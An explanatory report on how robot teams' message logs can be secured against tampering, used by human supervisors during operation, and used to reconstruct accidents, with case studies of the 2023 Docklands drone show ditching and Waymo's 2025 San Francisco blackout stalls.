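In *Robot swarms neutralize harmful Byzantine robots using a blockchain-based token economy*, Strobel, Pacheco and Dorigo (2023) had up to 24 small physical robots, each with a cheap single-board computer, run a ledger among themselves. The robots drove over a floor of black and white tiles and estimated the share of white ones, which was 25 percent. To submit an estimate, a robot had to spend tokens. A program on the ledger rejected estimates too far from the rest and rewarded robots whose estimates it accepted, so robots that sent false estimates ran out of tokens.

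When nine of the 24 robots always reported 0 percent, the median error stayed below 2.2 percentage points. Averaging those zeros with accurate reports from the other 15 would have given about 15.6 percent, an error of more than nine points. The experiment shows that very simple robots can maintain a shared ledger. But the false reports stood out because all the robots were measuring the same floor. The ledger would have stored them just as securely as the true ones. If only one robot sees an obstacle, there is nothing to compare its report with. The ledger also depends on a majority of the robots agreeing on its contents.

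*Exploring Hedera Hashgraph for Efficient Data Transfer in MOOS-IvP Aquaticus Testbed*, by Bharadwaj, James and Novitzky at West Point, the US military academy, describes a ledger for unmanned boats that play capture the flag. The ledger was meant to share the positions of the flags and which boats had been tagged. The researchers tested it on up to ten virtual machines, not on boats. A single machine took 45 milliseconds per entry and handled about 300 entries a second, while several machines took 80 milliseconds and handled 250. After a simulated failure, the machines agreed again within five seconds. The researchers note that the simulation left out communication delays at sea and hardware failures, and they plan physical trials.

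The ledger could record only 250 entries a second, and one TurtleBot3 produced 1,000 messages a second. The ledger could easily handle one fingerprint per topic per second, so it makes sense to put fingerprints on a ledger rather than messages.

*Robotchain* (2019) proposes a ledger for the actions of factory robots, and *Event-driven Fabric Blockchain -- ROS 2 Interface* (2023) sends data between robots and a remote operator through a ledger. The 2023 experiments used automated scripts in place of the operator, so they do not show how people cope with the system.

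### The Agent Audit Trail proposal

Robot teams have no established common format for tamper-evident logs. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes one for software agents. It is an Internet-Draft, a working paper that one person submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes technical standards for the internet. It is not an IETF standard, and the version of 19 August 2026 expires on 19 February 2027.

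The draft requires a SHA-256 hash chain for each agent session but leaves signatures optional. When a session ends, the software calculates a fingerprint of the whole session, and the draft recommends storing this fingerprint in a separate system. An outside service can add a timestamp to show that a record existed by a certain time. Sharif considers an agent's own records weaker evidence because the agent could leave things out, and recommends a separate recorder with its own key for systems that need more trust.

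These ideas would also suit robots, but two of the draft's privacy rules could hinder an accident investigation. Records contain only fingerprints of an agent's inputs and outputs, not the data itself. Investigators could use a fingerprint to check a copy of an order sent to a robot, but could not recover the order if every copy was gone. The draft also allows a company to replace a record with a marker that keeps the original fingerprint, so that the chain can still be checked. This is meant for requests under data protection law, but a company could use it to remove an embarrassing record, and investigators would see that a record was missing without knowing what it contained.

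### False messages, missing entries and stolen keys

A signature shows who sent a message, but not whether the message is true. Haeberlen and colleagues give the example of a weather station that reports a light breeze as a gale. The station's log would pass every check, and only another source, such as a second station nearby, could expose the error. Likewise, if a robot with a faulty scanner reports an empty aisle, its signed message proves only that it made the report.

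These methods also can't show that the recorder logged everything. If a robot's software never writes an entry for a near miss, there is no entry to sign or seal. PeerReview can expose a missing message if an honest partner logged its side of the exchange, but not if both sides left it out. It also can't detect an event that never affected a message.

Someone who steals a robot's key can forge messages that carry the robot's valid signature, but can't change entries sealed before the theft without causing a mismatch. The company often controls the computers that hold the keys, so it could rewrite a log from the beginning and sign every entry again. An independent recorder with its own key makes this harder, and fingerprints already stored outside the company would reveal the rewrite.

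The time of sealing therefore matters. If a company first seals its log two days after a collision, the seal shows only that nobody has changed it since then.

### A ledger or an outside party?

Instead of using a ledger, a company can keep an ordinary signed log and regularly send the log's latest fingerprint to an outside party. Fifty robots that each send a 32-byte fingerprint every minute would produce only about 2.3 megabytes a day, not counting signatures and network overhead. The outside party only needs to store each fingerprint with its arrival time, and the fingerprints reveal nothing about the company's orders.

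Everyone has to trust the outside party, which might lose the fingerprints or help the company replace them. With a ledger, no single party can do this alone, and the ledger's software can refuse entries that break the rules. A ledger is useful when several companies share a site and can't agree on whom to trust, or when a swarm is out of contact with the outside world and may have no one else to send its fingerprints to.

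But a ledger protects against a dishonest company only if that company doesn't control most of the copies. If one warehouse operator owns all the computers that run the ledger, it offers little more protection than an ordinary database. White and colleagues warn that trust may falter if there are too few participants or one of them dominates. They also point out that a blockchain preserves the order of events but not their exact time. Someone still has to keep the full log, since the ledger in their design holds only fingerprints.

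For a typical warehouse with one operator and a central coordinator, a signed log with fingerprints stored by outside parties seems a better choice than a ledger. It is simpler, and sending the fingerprints to two unrelated parties greatly reduces the risk from one of them being dishonest or losing them. A ledger makes more sense where several companies' robots work together and each company runs part of the ledger. This judgement is based on the designs, because the robot projects described here did not test their ledgers against a signed log of this kind.

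### Who should hold the record?

Each possible holder of the log has some advantage, but none is free of interests of its own.

| Holder | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Already stores the log and knows the site | May be liable for how it ran the robots |
| Manufacturer | Can decode the data and explain the software | May be liable for a defect |
| Insurer | Does not run the robots and wants to know the cause | May save money if the log shows that the policy does not cover the loss |
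| Regulator | Can compare sites and may have the power to demand records | Needs staff and storage, and may have approved the system |

It helps if the operator keeps the log, which is large and may contain business secrets or images of workers, while the insurer or regulator keeps the fingerprints. In a similar design by White and colleagues, the manufacturer preserves the log, an independent recorder writes the entries, the operator has a say in who may use them, and regulators can check the result. White and colleagues consider it impractical to send mobile robots' complete logs over the network, and expect this to conflict with data retention rules.

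Lodged fingerprints prove that a record existed, but investigators can't use them to reconstruct a log that the operator has lost or destroyed. After a serious accident, someone other than the operator and the manufacturer should therefore copy the full log as soon as possible and check the copy against the fingerprints.

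## What can a supervisor do with the messages while the robots are working?

Suppose a supervisor sees from their positions that three robots have stopped in a warehouse aisle, and reads their latest messages to find out why. Robots 0007 and 0015 have requested entry to zone 12, and the coordinator has queued both requests because robot 0022 still has permission to be there. Robot 0022 reports that it has lost track of its position, so it can't leave. The supervisor sends a worker to robot 0022 and leaves the other two alone, since they will move on once the zone is free.

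The messages also show which orders each robot is following and which it has yet to confirm. This matters when a supervisor wants to give a delayed job to another robot. If the first robot received the order but its confirmation got lost, both robots may set off for the same shelf. It is safer to cancel the first order and wait for the robot to confirm the cancellation before reassigning the job.

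Software can also compare permissions. If two robots have valid permission to enter a zone that has room for only one, the software can warn the supervisor before either arrives. This check misses a forklift whose driver never asks for permission.

When a robot does something odd, such as turning away from its usual route, the supervisor can use the order number in its status message to find the order that changed the route. An earlier message may show that a colleague closed an aisle an hour ago and forgot to reopen it. This search takes seconds if each message identifies the one that prompted it, and much longer if the supervisor has to guess which messages are connected from their times.

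The supervisor can pause one robot, cancel its order, close an area or stop the whole team. Each choice has side effects. A robot that stops in a junction blocks the others, and a drone that switches off its motors falls.

A supervisor cannot monitor working robots by reading all their messages. Fifty robots that each send one message a second produce 180,000 messages an hour, and a person who read one message every second without a break would see only 2 percent of them. Software therefore has to select which messages to show, and the supervisor will not see the rest until someone searches the log.

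### How many robots can one person handle?

The computer scientists Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich proposed a simple estimate called fan-out, which uses two times. Neglect time is how long a robot works acceptably without attention, and interaction time is how long the supervisor needs to deal with it when it needs attention.

Fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

If a robot can work alone for 100 seconds and then needs 20 seconds of help, fan-out is 100 ÷ 20 + 1 = 6. While the first robot works alone, the supervisor can help five others for 20 seconds each, then return to the first just as it needs help again.

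This leaves the supervisor no spare time. The estimate also assumes that switching between robots takes no time. If the supervisor needs 10 seconds to work out what each robot was doing, the interaction time rises to 30 seconds and fan-out drops to about four.

The formula also assumes that robots need help at evenly spaced times. If all six call at once, the last one waits 100 seconds. The formula treats the robots as independent too, although in a team one stopped robot may hold up several others. Robots that share a floor, a radio network and a map are likely to need help at the same time, so fan-out is better treated as an upper limit on how many robots one person can supervise when few problems occur, and not as a staffing plan.

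The pilot of a drone show can supervise the whole swarm as if it were a single machine, because one command can go to every drone. But if many drones develop separate faults, the same limit applies, because the pilot has to deal with them one at a time.

### Software that checks the messages

A runtime monitor is a program that compares messages with rules while the robots are working. A rule might read:

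*Every "hold" must be acknowledged within 200 milliseconds, otherwise stop.*

Engineers often write the first half in temporal logic, a notation for statements about time:

G (hold → F≤200 ms acknowledged)

G means "at all times" and F≤200 ms means "at some point within the next 200 milliseconds". When the coordinator sends a hold, the monitor stores the message number and the robot's number and starts a timer. If the robot acknowledges that hold in time, the monitor deletes the entry. Otherwise it sends a stop command and alerts the supervisor. Without the message number, a late reply to an earlier hold could satisfy the rule by mistake. The monitor should also measure both times with its own clock, in case the robot's clock is wrong.

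The time limit depends on the machines. A robot moving at 2 metres a second travels 40 centimetres in 200 milliseconds. If a VDA 5050 robot can send status updates only every half second, it will often miss a 200-millisecond limit even when it is working correctly, so the site would need a longer limit or a separate acknowledgement.

A strict rule can also cause many false alarms. If each of 50 robots receives one hold a minute, the coordinator sends 3,000 holds an hour. Even if 99.9 percent of the acknowledgements arrive in time, the monitor will stop a robot three times an hour. Staff may then begin to ignore the monitor or switch it off.

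If a robot is out of radio contact, neither the hold nor the stop command will reach it. Robots therefore also need an onboard rule, such as stopping when they have received no messages from the coordinator for a set time. The monitor can also stop other robots nearby, which may still be in contact.

A robot may also acknowledge a hold it cannot carry out, so a second rule should check the telemetry, for example to confirm that the robot's position stays within half a metre afterwards. Even then, a monitor can only detect problems that someone thought of when writing the rules.

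### Turning logs into explanations

When an alarm shows that a robot has broken a rule, the supervisor still has to find out why, and robot logs are hard to read. Researchers have tried to turn them into plain language, with software or by hand.

*Enhancing Trust in Autonomous Agents* (Fernández-Becerra, González-Santamarta and colleagues, 2024) describes a system from the University of León for robots that use ROS. A recorder stores the robot's messages and puts fingerprints of them on a public blockchain. A second program removes entries it classifies as unimportant and links the rest. A language model then uses these entries to explain the robot's behaviour and answer questions about it, such as why the robot gave up a goal or changed its route.

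The researchers tested the system in three navigation scenarios and had people and a language model rate the explanations. They report that the explanations were accurate and easy to understand, and that recording had little effect on the robot's performance. But the fingerprints can't show that the model interpreted the material correctly, or that the filter kept the entry that mattered. A supervisor who may stop a whole team because of an explanation should be able to open the log entries behind it.

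In *Robotic Journaling*, Ho, Morrell and colleagues (2025) translated logs by hand. The logs came from a NASA Jet Propulsion Laboratory team that sent robots into mines, caves and tunnels for a competition run by DARPA, the US military research agency. They contained messages from the robots and notes by the operators. The researchers first met the operators to define every abbreviation, then turned 536 pages of logs from 151 days of tests into 228 pages of narrative. For example, they rewrote the entry "LO front end on Husky taking >20s to reset map" as a sentence explaining that the robot's localization system needed more than 20 seconds to reset its map.

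The early translations went line by line and were hard to read, so the writers began to combine entries into paragraphs. This made the text clearer but lost information. In one published example, the log includes the time of each event and a record that a program on the base station had crashed, but the narrative leaves out both. This may not matter much for the study's purpose, which was to understand how people come to trust robots, but a supervisor trying to restore control would want to know about the crash.

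Ho and colleagues did this work after the tests, so it couldn't help the operators during them. They want to automate the method and run it in near real time, with a person still checking the results. The list of abbreviations would already be useful on a supervisor's screen.

A summary also has to deal with reports that disagree. Bezerra and Yamazaki (2026), in *A Benchmark and Layered Evaluation Protocol for Evidence-Grounded Shared Belief Updating*, tested this with 350 artificial scenarios. In each one, reports from robots and sensors arrive one after another, and a language model has to judge whether an object, such as a pressure gauge, is normal or faulty. Some reports are out of date, come from unreliable sources or contradict each other. The benchmark calculates the correct judgement after every report with a fixed formula that gives less weight to unreliable sources. For example,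 a report with 90 percent confidence from a source with reliability 0.5 counts as 70 percent.

The models often went wrong in the middle of a scenario. With three of the four main data formats, one model's accuracy fell to between 20 and 25 percent after the third report, which was often the one that challenged the earlier evidence. After the fourth report, its accuracy recovered to between 62 and 81 percent. With the remaining format, its accuracy never fell below 64 percent. A test that scored only the final answer would have missed most of these errors. A supervisor reads the summary while reports are still coming in, and is most likely to need it when they conflict. The models were small, with at most 12 billion parameters, and larger ones might do better.

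The same project includes a short demonstration of how a contradiction can trigger a check. A robot first reports that a gauge is normal, with 82 percent confidence, and the software sets its decision to "monitor". The same robot then reports that the gauge is abnormal, with 77 percent confidence. The software detects the contradiction and changes the decision to "verify". Its combined estimate is 51.6 percent for normal, which is nearly even, so asking for another look is sensible. But the recording contains only these two observations, and Bezerra and Yamazaki state that the replay is not an empirical robot evaluation. The replay shows that the software can process a recorded log, but it doesn't test whether such checks help a supervisor.

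They also tried having a fixed set of rules override the language model whenever the two chose different actions. In 49.4 percent of decisions, the rules replaced a proposal that the evidence supported. In a live system, it may be better to refer some disagreements to the supervisor than to always follow the same program, though each referral takes some of the supervisor's time.

### The Docklands drone show

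On 14 July 2023, a company tried to fly 500 drones over Victoria Harbour in Docklands, Melbourne, before a sports event, and 427 of them ended up in the water. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) investigation report, *Control issues and ditching involving RPA swarm of 500 Damoda Newton 2.2* (2025), describes in detail what the crew could see and do.

Each drone followed its own list of timed positions, at least about 1.5 metres from its neighbours. The drones had no sensors for avoiding one another, so they relied on each being in its planned position on time. They exchanged data over Wi-Fi with a laptop that served as the ground control station. The manufacturer, Damoda, had set a wind limit of 8 metres a second, or about 15.6 knots.

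The crew measured a wind of 14 knots on the ground 13 minutes before launch. The pilot in command pointed out that they had no measurement at the altitude where the drones would fly. The company's wind plan allowed them to send up a single drone to check, but the pilot didn't know about this option and it wasn't on the pre-flight checklists.

The pilot had little time to think about the wind. A boat's mast stood in the drones' path, and moving the show took up 18 of the last 30 minutes because the pilot had never done it before and needed help by telephone. The copilot had little recent experience of shows, so the pilot also took on some of the copilot's tasks. The harbour was closed to boats for only 15 minutes, the client was waiting, and the company's new chief executive had come to watch. When the copilot read out the last checklist item, about the pilot's confidence, the pilot answered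 "terrified", but the launch went ahead.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 18:30:15 | The pilot gives the launch command |
| 18:30:42 | The copilot notices more than 50 drones reporting that they are out of position |
| 18:31:11 | The swarm automatically sets off for the show area |
| 18:31:33 | The pilot sees drones at the top falling into others |
| 18:31:43 | The pilot tries to make the swarm hold its position, but has not selected any drones |
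| 18:31:48 | A second hold command reaches every connected drone |
| 18:32:24 | The pilot tells the copilot to switch off the motors of a drone that has flown away |
| 18:32:30 to 18:32:50 | The ground station loses contact with almost 400 drones |

The ground station calculated the wind speed from the drones' tilt, motor speed and position, and displayed it in the top right corner of the screen throughout. The wind exceeded the limit within half a minute of the launch command, and rose from 8.3 to 18.5 metres a second in 40 seconds as the swarm moved towards the show area. The software gave no alarm, and neither the pilot nor the copilot knew that the wind speed display existed. Damoda had added it in a new version, for which the company had given its pilots no formal training. The pilot and copilot both said afterwards that they would have ended the show if they had noticed the figure.

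ATSB found that the lack of an alarm increased the risk, and recommended that Damoda add one. Damoda had said that this was technically possible and that it was considering it. ATSB did not list the missing alarm as a cause of the accident because it could not determine whether an alarm would have alerted the crew both to the existence of the wind display and to the wind being too strong.

The crew saw the position errors, which the software coloured blue. Blue meant that the pilot only had to watch them and step in if a drone drifted further away. This makes sense for one drone, but when more than 50 drones report the same error within half a minute, the errors probably have a common cause. A monitor that counted such reports could have raised an alarm even without a wind measurement. The copilot noticed the errors 29 seconds before the swarm left the launch area, but the pilot did not give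 the first hold command until 61 seconds after the copilot mentioned them.

When that command failed, the pilot noticed within four seconds and repeated it. The software worked well here, because it could show a warning when a command did not reach the drones. The second command arrived, and when contact broke off, most drones were still reporting that they were holding position. But they were sinking, because their motors could not hold them up in the wind even at full power. In a log with only the command and the reported mode, the drones would appear to have obeyed.

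By then the pilot had no good command left. The drones could return to the launch point, but many were likely to collide if they all did so at once. The pilot tried to bring back those with the most serious errors one by one. More than 400 drones were showing errors, and dealing with 400 at three seconds each would have taken 20 minutes. The ground station lost contact with most of them less than 100 seconds after the swarm set off.

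Divers recovered 236 of the drones. The company now tests the wind with single drones before a show, has two approved pilots at every show and sets several points at which the crew must decide whether to continue. It also keeps other people away from the crew during the final preparations.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across a large part of San Francisco, and many of Waymo's driverless taxis stopped in the street. The taxis sent requests for human attention, but people could not answer them quickly enough.

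Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a junction where every vehicle must stop and take its turn. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), they crossed more than 7,000 dark lights on the day of the power cut. A car sometimes asks a remote worker to confirm that it may proceed, and Waymo reported in a filing with the California regulator that the car waits until someone has dealt with its request. The power cut caused a sudden rise in these requests, the queue grew, and the delays added to the traffic jams. Waymo had introduced the confirmations as a precaution when its fleet was smaller. According to the same filing, 829 of its vehicles were in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 p.m.

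Waymo said at a later hearing that about 70 people were on duty at any time to help its whole fleet (CBS News, *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall about their vehicles' actions*). Republic World (2025) put the fleet at more than 2,500 vehicles, or about 36 per person. If each answer takes 20 seconds, the fan-out formula shows that one person can keep up with 36 cars only if each car drives for 700 seconds, or nearly 12 minutes, between requests. If a power cut reduces that driving time to three minutes, one person can handle only 10 cars, and the whole staff only 700. The 20 seconds and three minutes are invented, but they show how a staff that is large enough on a normal day can fall behind within minutes.

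A commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society describes robotaxis also blocking one another, so that some had to move before others could. Remote workers who treat each car as a separate case may find this hard to sort out, because they need to see the whole group to decide which car should move first.

CBS News also attributes the stalls to a mobile phone network failure that cut the cars off from Waymo. More staff or fewer requests would help if requests were stuck in a queue, but a car whose request never arrives needs to be able to get out of the way by itself. The message log could show how many cars were in each situation. But Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that when the state regulator publicly asked for the number of stalled vehicles and a timeline, Waymo's representative declined, citing trade secrets. CBS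 News reports 63 cases of cars stopped in intersections. GSMinfo's *Погасли светофоры — и роботакси замерли*, a Russian-language summary of an investigation by the magazine Fast Company, gives nearly 1,600 stops of two minutes or longer.

People outside the company noticed the problem and had trouble reporting it. Mass Transit's *CA* (2026) describes text messages from Mayor Daniel Lurie to Waymo's chief executive. At 5:46 p.m. he told her that a car was blocking a fire engine on its way to a fire. Waymo paused its service at 6 p.m., but the texts suggest that the mayor did not learn this straight away. At the hearing, Waymo apologised for having been hard for city agencies to reach.

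In Fortune (2025), Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving vehicle safety, called the episode an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. Missy Cummings of George Mason University drew a similar lesson in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) and called for rules on how companies use remote assistance. Billy Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, took the opposite view at the time of the hearing, telling CBS News that the cars would be safer with less human involvement.

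Waymo's own remedy is partly in line with Riggs's view. The company has begun to give its cars information about power cuts so that they can cross dark junctions more decisively. This should reduce requests, but it also removes a human check from some decisions. The city's complaints continued after the change. ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown fed holiday traffic* (2026) reports that the mayor asked the state for stricter standards after Waymo vehicles were involved in gridlock on the Fourth of July.

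### From available data to oversight

To oversee the robots through their messages, a supervisor needs to be alerted to a problem, understand it, and have the time and authority to intervene. Putting a person in front of a screen does not ensure any of these, even where the law requires human oversight.

A company can test whether supervisors notice problems by putting a simulated fault on their screens during an ordinary shift and measuring how long they take to react. It should repeat the test after every software update, using any new display or warning. To check that supervisors understand a message, it can ask them what the message means and what will happen if they do nothing. At Docklands, asking the pilots how strong the wind was at show height might have revealed that neither knew about the display that showed it.

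How long a supervisor has to act depends on how fast the situation gets worse. If two robots will collide in three seconds, and a supervisor needs ten to read the alarm and choose a command, software has to stop the robots first and leave the next decision to the supervisor. Supervisors are more useful for slower decisions, such as whether to launch in rising wind or keep a taxi service running during a power cut. They need to make these decisions early, while they still have good options.

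A supervisor's authority must include permission to stop work even when a client or a senior colleague wants it to continue. The Docklands pilot had the final say, but the copilot was the company's chief remote pilot and had said conditions were suitable. A rule that automatically cancelled the show above a set wind speed would have made it easier for the pilot to refuse. Emergency services also need a quick way to reach someone with this authority.

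The log can help a company check these conditions if it records when an alarm appeared, when someone opened it, which command followed and whether the robots carried it out. If most alarms stay unopened for several minutes, the company can learn before an accident that it has too few people or too many alarms.

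## How is an accident reconstructed from the logs of several robots?

Suppose two vehicles collide at a junction in a warehouse. The coordinator's log shows that it ordered vehicle 2 to hold, but vehicle 2's log shows it entering the junction a tenth of a second before the coordinator sent that order. Both logs may record the correct events, but at least one has a wrong timestamp.

*Robot Accident Investigation* (Winfield, Winkle and colleagues, 2020) says investigators should find out what happened, why it happened and how to prevent it from happening again. To work out what happened in an accident involving several robots, investigators secure the logs, correct the timestamps for clock errors, merge the records and establish which events could have influenced which others. They then compare the result with video, damage and witness accounts, and can replay the logs to test rival explanations.

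### Securing the logs

Investigators first have to save the buffered data of every robot nearby, before the robots overwrite it or someone restarts them.

Investigators should copy each log in its original form. Cleaning a log makes it easier to analyse but can remove an odd reading that turns out to matter. *Autonomous mobile robot operations logistics* (2026), a dataset covering a mobile robot's work shifts, includes both a raw and a cleaned table of the robot's states for each shift.

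Investigators should also compare every machine's clock with a reliable one before anyone restarts or reconnects the machine, because many computers set their clocks automatically when they join a network. If a robot's clock was 400 milliseconds slow during the accident and corrects itself an hour later, the log still contains the wrong times, but nobody can measure the error directly any more.

*ETA* (2026), a proposal for robots directed by AI agents, lists the evidence that researchers should archive for every batch of tests on real robots. The list includes the source of each timestamp and how the machines synchronised their clocks. Researchers must also report the time of every human intervention. Accident investigators need the same information and can get it much more easily if the site has recorded it beforehand.

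### Correcting the clocks

A computer's clock usually counts the vibrations of a quartz crystal. No two crystals vibrate at exactly the same rate, so two robots' clocks show increasingly different times, which engineers call clock drift. *Time, clocks, and the ordering of events*, an unsigned online guide, puts the drift of unsynchronised clocks at tens of parts per million. At 50 parts per million, a clock gains or loses 4.3 seconds a day and is off by 400 milliseconds after 2 hours and 13 minutes.

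To limit drift, machines regularly compare their clocks with a time server and adjust them, commonly using the Network Time Protocol (NTP). According to the guide, ordinary computers using NTP typically stay within a few milliseconds. But a vehicle out of wireless coverage for hours can't reach the server during that time, and a wrong setting can leave synchronisation switched off without anyone noticing.

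In the junction accident, the coordinator's clock is correct and vehicle 2's clock is 400 milliseconds slow. The order takes 50 milliseconds to arrive.

| Event | Time in the log | True time |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinator sends "hold" | 12:00:05.000 | 12:00:05.000 |
| Vehicle 2 receives "hold" | 12:00:04.650 | 12:00:05.050 |
| Vehicle 2 enters the junction | 12:00:04.900 | 12:00:05.300 |

If investigators sort the log entries by their recorded times, the vehicle appears to have entered the junction before the coordinator sent the order. It actually entered 250 milliseconds after receiving the order. Investigators can tell that a clock was wrong because the receipt is timed 350 milliseconds before the order was sent, and a message can't arrive before it is sent. Without the receipt, the two logs would show only that the vehicle entered the junction at 04.900 and the coordinator sent the order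 at 05.000, which is plausible enough that investigators would have no reason to suspect a clock error.

The receipt also shows that the vehicle's clock was at least 350 milliseconds slow. To find an upper limit, investigators need a message in the other direction. Suppose the vehicle confirmed the order at 04.700 by its own clock, and the coordinator received the confirmation at 05.150. The confirmation can't have arrived before the vehicle sent it, so the clock was at most 450 milliseconds slow. If both messages took equally long, the error lies halfway between the limits:

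((4.650 − 5.000) + (4.700 − 5.150)) ÷ 2 = −0.400 seconds

NTP uses the same calculation to set clocks. But if the wireless link had to resend one of the messages, the two messages did not take equally long, and the true error could be anywhere between the two limits. Investigators should therefore give the time of entry as a range, from 05.250 to 05.350. The interval of 250 milliseconds between receipt and entry is much more certain, because the vehicle timed both events with the same clock.

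The clock error also changes over time, so a correction that is right for the collision may be wrong for an event an hour earlier. If the vehicle's clock was 220 milliseconds slow at 11:00 and 400 milliseconds slow at 12:00, investigators can estimate that it was about 310 milliseconds slow at 11:30. A sudden jump in the error suggests that the software reset the clock. If it did, investigators need separate corrections for the periods before and after the reset.

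### Could the vehicle have obeyed?

Once investigators have corrected the clock, vehicle 2 appears to be at fault for a different reason. It received an order to hold and then drove into the junction.

The vehicle was travelling at 1.5 metres a second, so it covered about 0.38 metres between receiving the order and entering the junction. If it brakes at 1 metre per second squared, it needs 1.5² ÷ (2 × 1) = 1.125 metres to stop, so it could not have stopped before the junction.

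At that speed, the vehicle needed to start braking 0.75 seconds before reaching the junction. With 50 milliseconds allowed for the message to arrive, the coordinator had to send the order by 12:00:04.500, half a second earlier than it did. Investigators should therefore look into why the coordinator sent it so late.

Investigators should still check whether the vehicle tried to stop. If it had braked as soon as it received the order, its speed would have fallen to 1.25 metres a second after 250 milliseconds. If the telemetry still shows 1.5 metres a second at that point, the vehicle reacted slowly or not at all. That fault didn't cause it to enter the junction, but it could cause a later accident.

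### Merging the records

Investigators can now put the records on a common timeline. They should keep the original times next to the corrected ones, so that others can check the corrections.

Different programs often record different parts of what happened. The mobile robot dataset stores the dispatcher's events in one table and the robot's states in another. Each dispatcher event has a time and the number of any operation it belongs to, while the robot's table contains its speed and diagnostic messages. An investigator who wants to know why the robot stopped has to match entries across the two tables.

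The same message may appear in the logs of the sender, the receiver and a central recorder. Investigators need to match these entries by sender and message number, or they may count one order from the coordinator as three.

Even on a corrected timeline, some events are too close together to put in order. If vehicle 4 entered the junction at 05.320 and vehicle 2 entered between 05.250 and 05.350, investigators can't tell from the times which vehicle entered first. As the computer scientist Leslie Lamport remarks in the mathematics magazine Plus, real clocks may be neither perfectly accurate nor perfectly synchronised.

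### Which events could have influenced which?

*Time, Clocks, and the Ordering of Events in a Distributed System* (Lamport, 1978) shows how to order events without relying on clocks. It defines a relation called "happened before". Of two events on the same machine, the earlier one happened before the later one. The sending of a message happened before its receipt. If A happened before B and B happened before C, then A happened before C.

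This is enough to establish the order of events at the junction. The coordinator sent the hold before vehicle 2 received it, and vehicle 2 received it before entering. The coordinator therefore sent the hold before vehicle 2 entered, even if both clocks are wrong by hours.

Some pairs of events have no such order because no chain of messages leads from either event to the other. In that case, neither event could have influenced the other through the messages.

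Lamport also introduced the logical clock, a counter that each machine keeps. A machine adds one to its counter for every event and attaches the number to each message it sends. When it receives a message, it sets its counter to one more than the larger of its own number and the number in the message. Suppose the coordinator sends "hold" with the number 8, and vehicle 2's counter is at 3. The vehicle numbers the receipt 9 and then numbers its entry into the junction 10.

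An event that happened before another always has the smaller number, but a smaller number does not prove that the event happened before. Suppose vehicle 5 lifts a shelf in another hall and numbers this event 4, while the coordinator's hold order is number 8. If vehicle 5 has sent no messages, the lift did not influence the order. But vehicle 5 might have reported the lift to the coordinator, which then sent the order because of it. The two events could be numbered 4 and 8 in both cases.

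Different Lamport numbers therefore can't show that two events were independent. They only rule out influence in one direction. The hold has the higher number, so it can't have led to the lift. If the numbers are equal, neither event can have led to the other, but independent events often have different numbers.

A vector clock solves this problem by keeping a separate count for every machine. Anderson (2007), in *The meaning of "time" in a distributed system*, dates the idea to work by Mattern in 1989. Each machine adds one to its own count at every event and attaches the full list of counts to its messages. When it receives a message, it keeps the larger of the two counts for each machine, then adds one to its own. The table shows both kinds of clock when vehicle 5 has sent no messages.

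| Event | Lamport number | Vector clock (coordinator, vehicle 2, vehicle 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle 5 lifts a shelf | 4 | (0, 0, 4) |
| Coordinator sends "hold" | 8 | (8, 0, 0) |
| Vehicle 2 receives "hold" | 9 | (8, 4, 0) |
| Vehicle 2 enters the junction | 10 | (8, 5, 0) |

One event happened before another if none of its counts is larger and at least one is smaller. The sending of the hold, (8, 0, 0), happened before the entry, (8, 5, 0). The lift, (0, 0, 4), has a larger count for vehicle 5 than the hold and a smaller one for the coordinator, so neither happened before the other. If vehicle 5 had reported the lift, the hold's vector would be (8, 0, 5), which would show that the lift happened before the hold.

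Vector clocks take up more space. With 50 robots and a coordinator, each message needs 51 counts, or 204 bytes at 4 bytes each. This would add about a tenth to a 2-kilobyte message.

The standard VDA 5050 header includes neither kind of clock, but investigators can calculate both afterwards if they have the logs of all the machines and can match every message sent with its receipt. If a receipt is missing from the logs, two connected events may look independent.

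"Happened before" means only that one event could have influenced another. For example, Vehicle 2 may have received dozens of orders that morning, all of which happened before the collision. The absence of messages also doesn't prove that two robots had no effect on each other, since one may have blocked the other's path.

### Video, damage and witnesses

Investigators can use a collision to check the vehicles' clocks, because it jolts both vehicles at the same moment. If vehicle 2's motion sensor recorded the jolt at 05.700 and vehicle 4's at 06.100, their clocks were 400 milliseconds apart. This check doesn't depend on the messages. Investigators can match security camera footage of the impact to the logs in the same way, though at 30 images a second it can only fix the moment to within about 33 milliseconds.

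Physical evidence can also contradict a log. For example, if a robot's estimate of its own position was wrong, its log may show that it stopped at the line even though its tyre marks continue into the junction.

Witnesses can explain things that no machine recorded, such as a shouted instruction. But Winfield and colleagues warn that testimony can be unreliable, and want investigators to support any conclusion about causes with forensic evidence where they can. People also tend to describe social robots in human terms, for example as shy, according to investigators who spoke to Salvini, Pattinson and colleagues for *On Robots with Reasoning Capabilities and Human-like Appearance and Behaviour*. A witness who says that a robot "hesitated" may have seen it wait for permission, lose its connection or search for its position, so investigators should ask what the robot physically did.

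Salvini and colleagues also warn against the opposite mistake of trusting machine evidence too much. Judges and investigators may know that people lie and forget, yet assume a robot's data are accurate.

### Replay and causes

In a simple replay, investigators review the recording. *A System for Fast, Resilient, and Adaptable Loco-Manipulation Behaviors on Humanoid Robots* (2026) recommends software with a slider for moving through time, a 3D reconstruction of the robot and its surroundings, and graphs of the robot's control data. Engineers can then study details they had no time to watch while supervising the robot.

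To test an explanation, investigators have to rerun the software with the recorded inputs, change one thing and see whether the collision recurs. In the junction case, they can test whether the wireless network was to blame by removing its 50-millisecond delay. The vehicle is still only 0.45 metres from the junction when it receives the order, and enters anyway. If they instead send the order half a second earlier, the vehicle stops just in time, which supports the explanation that the coordinator sent the order too late.

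Before changing anything, investigators should check that the replay reproduces the actual collision. If the simulated vehicles miss each other, either the model or the data is wrong. The software has to produce the same outputs from the same inputs, as it does for the log checks in PeerReview. Otherwise, investigators need to run it many times.

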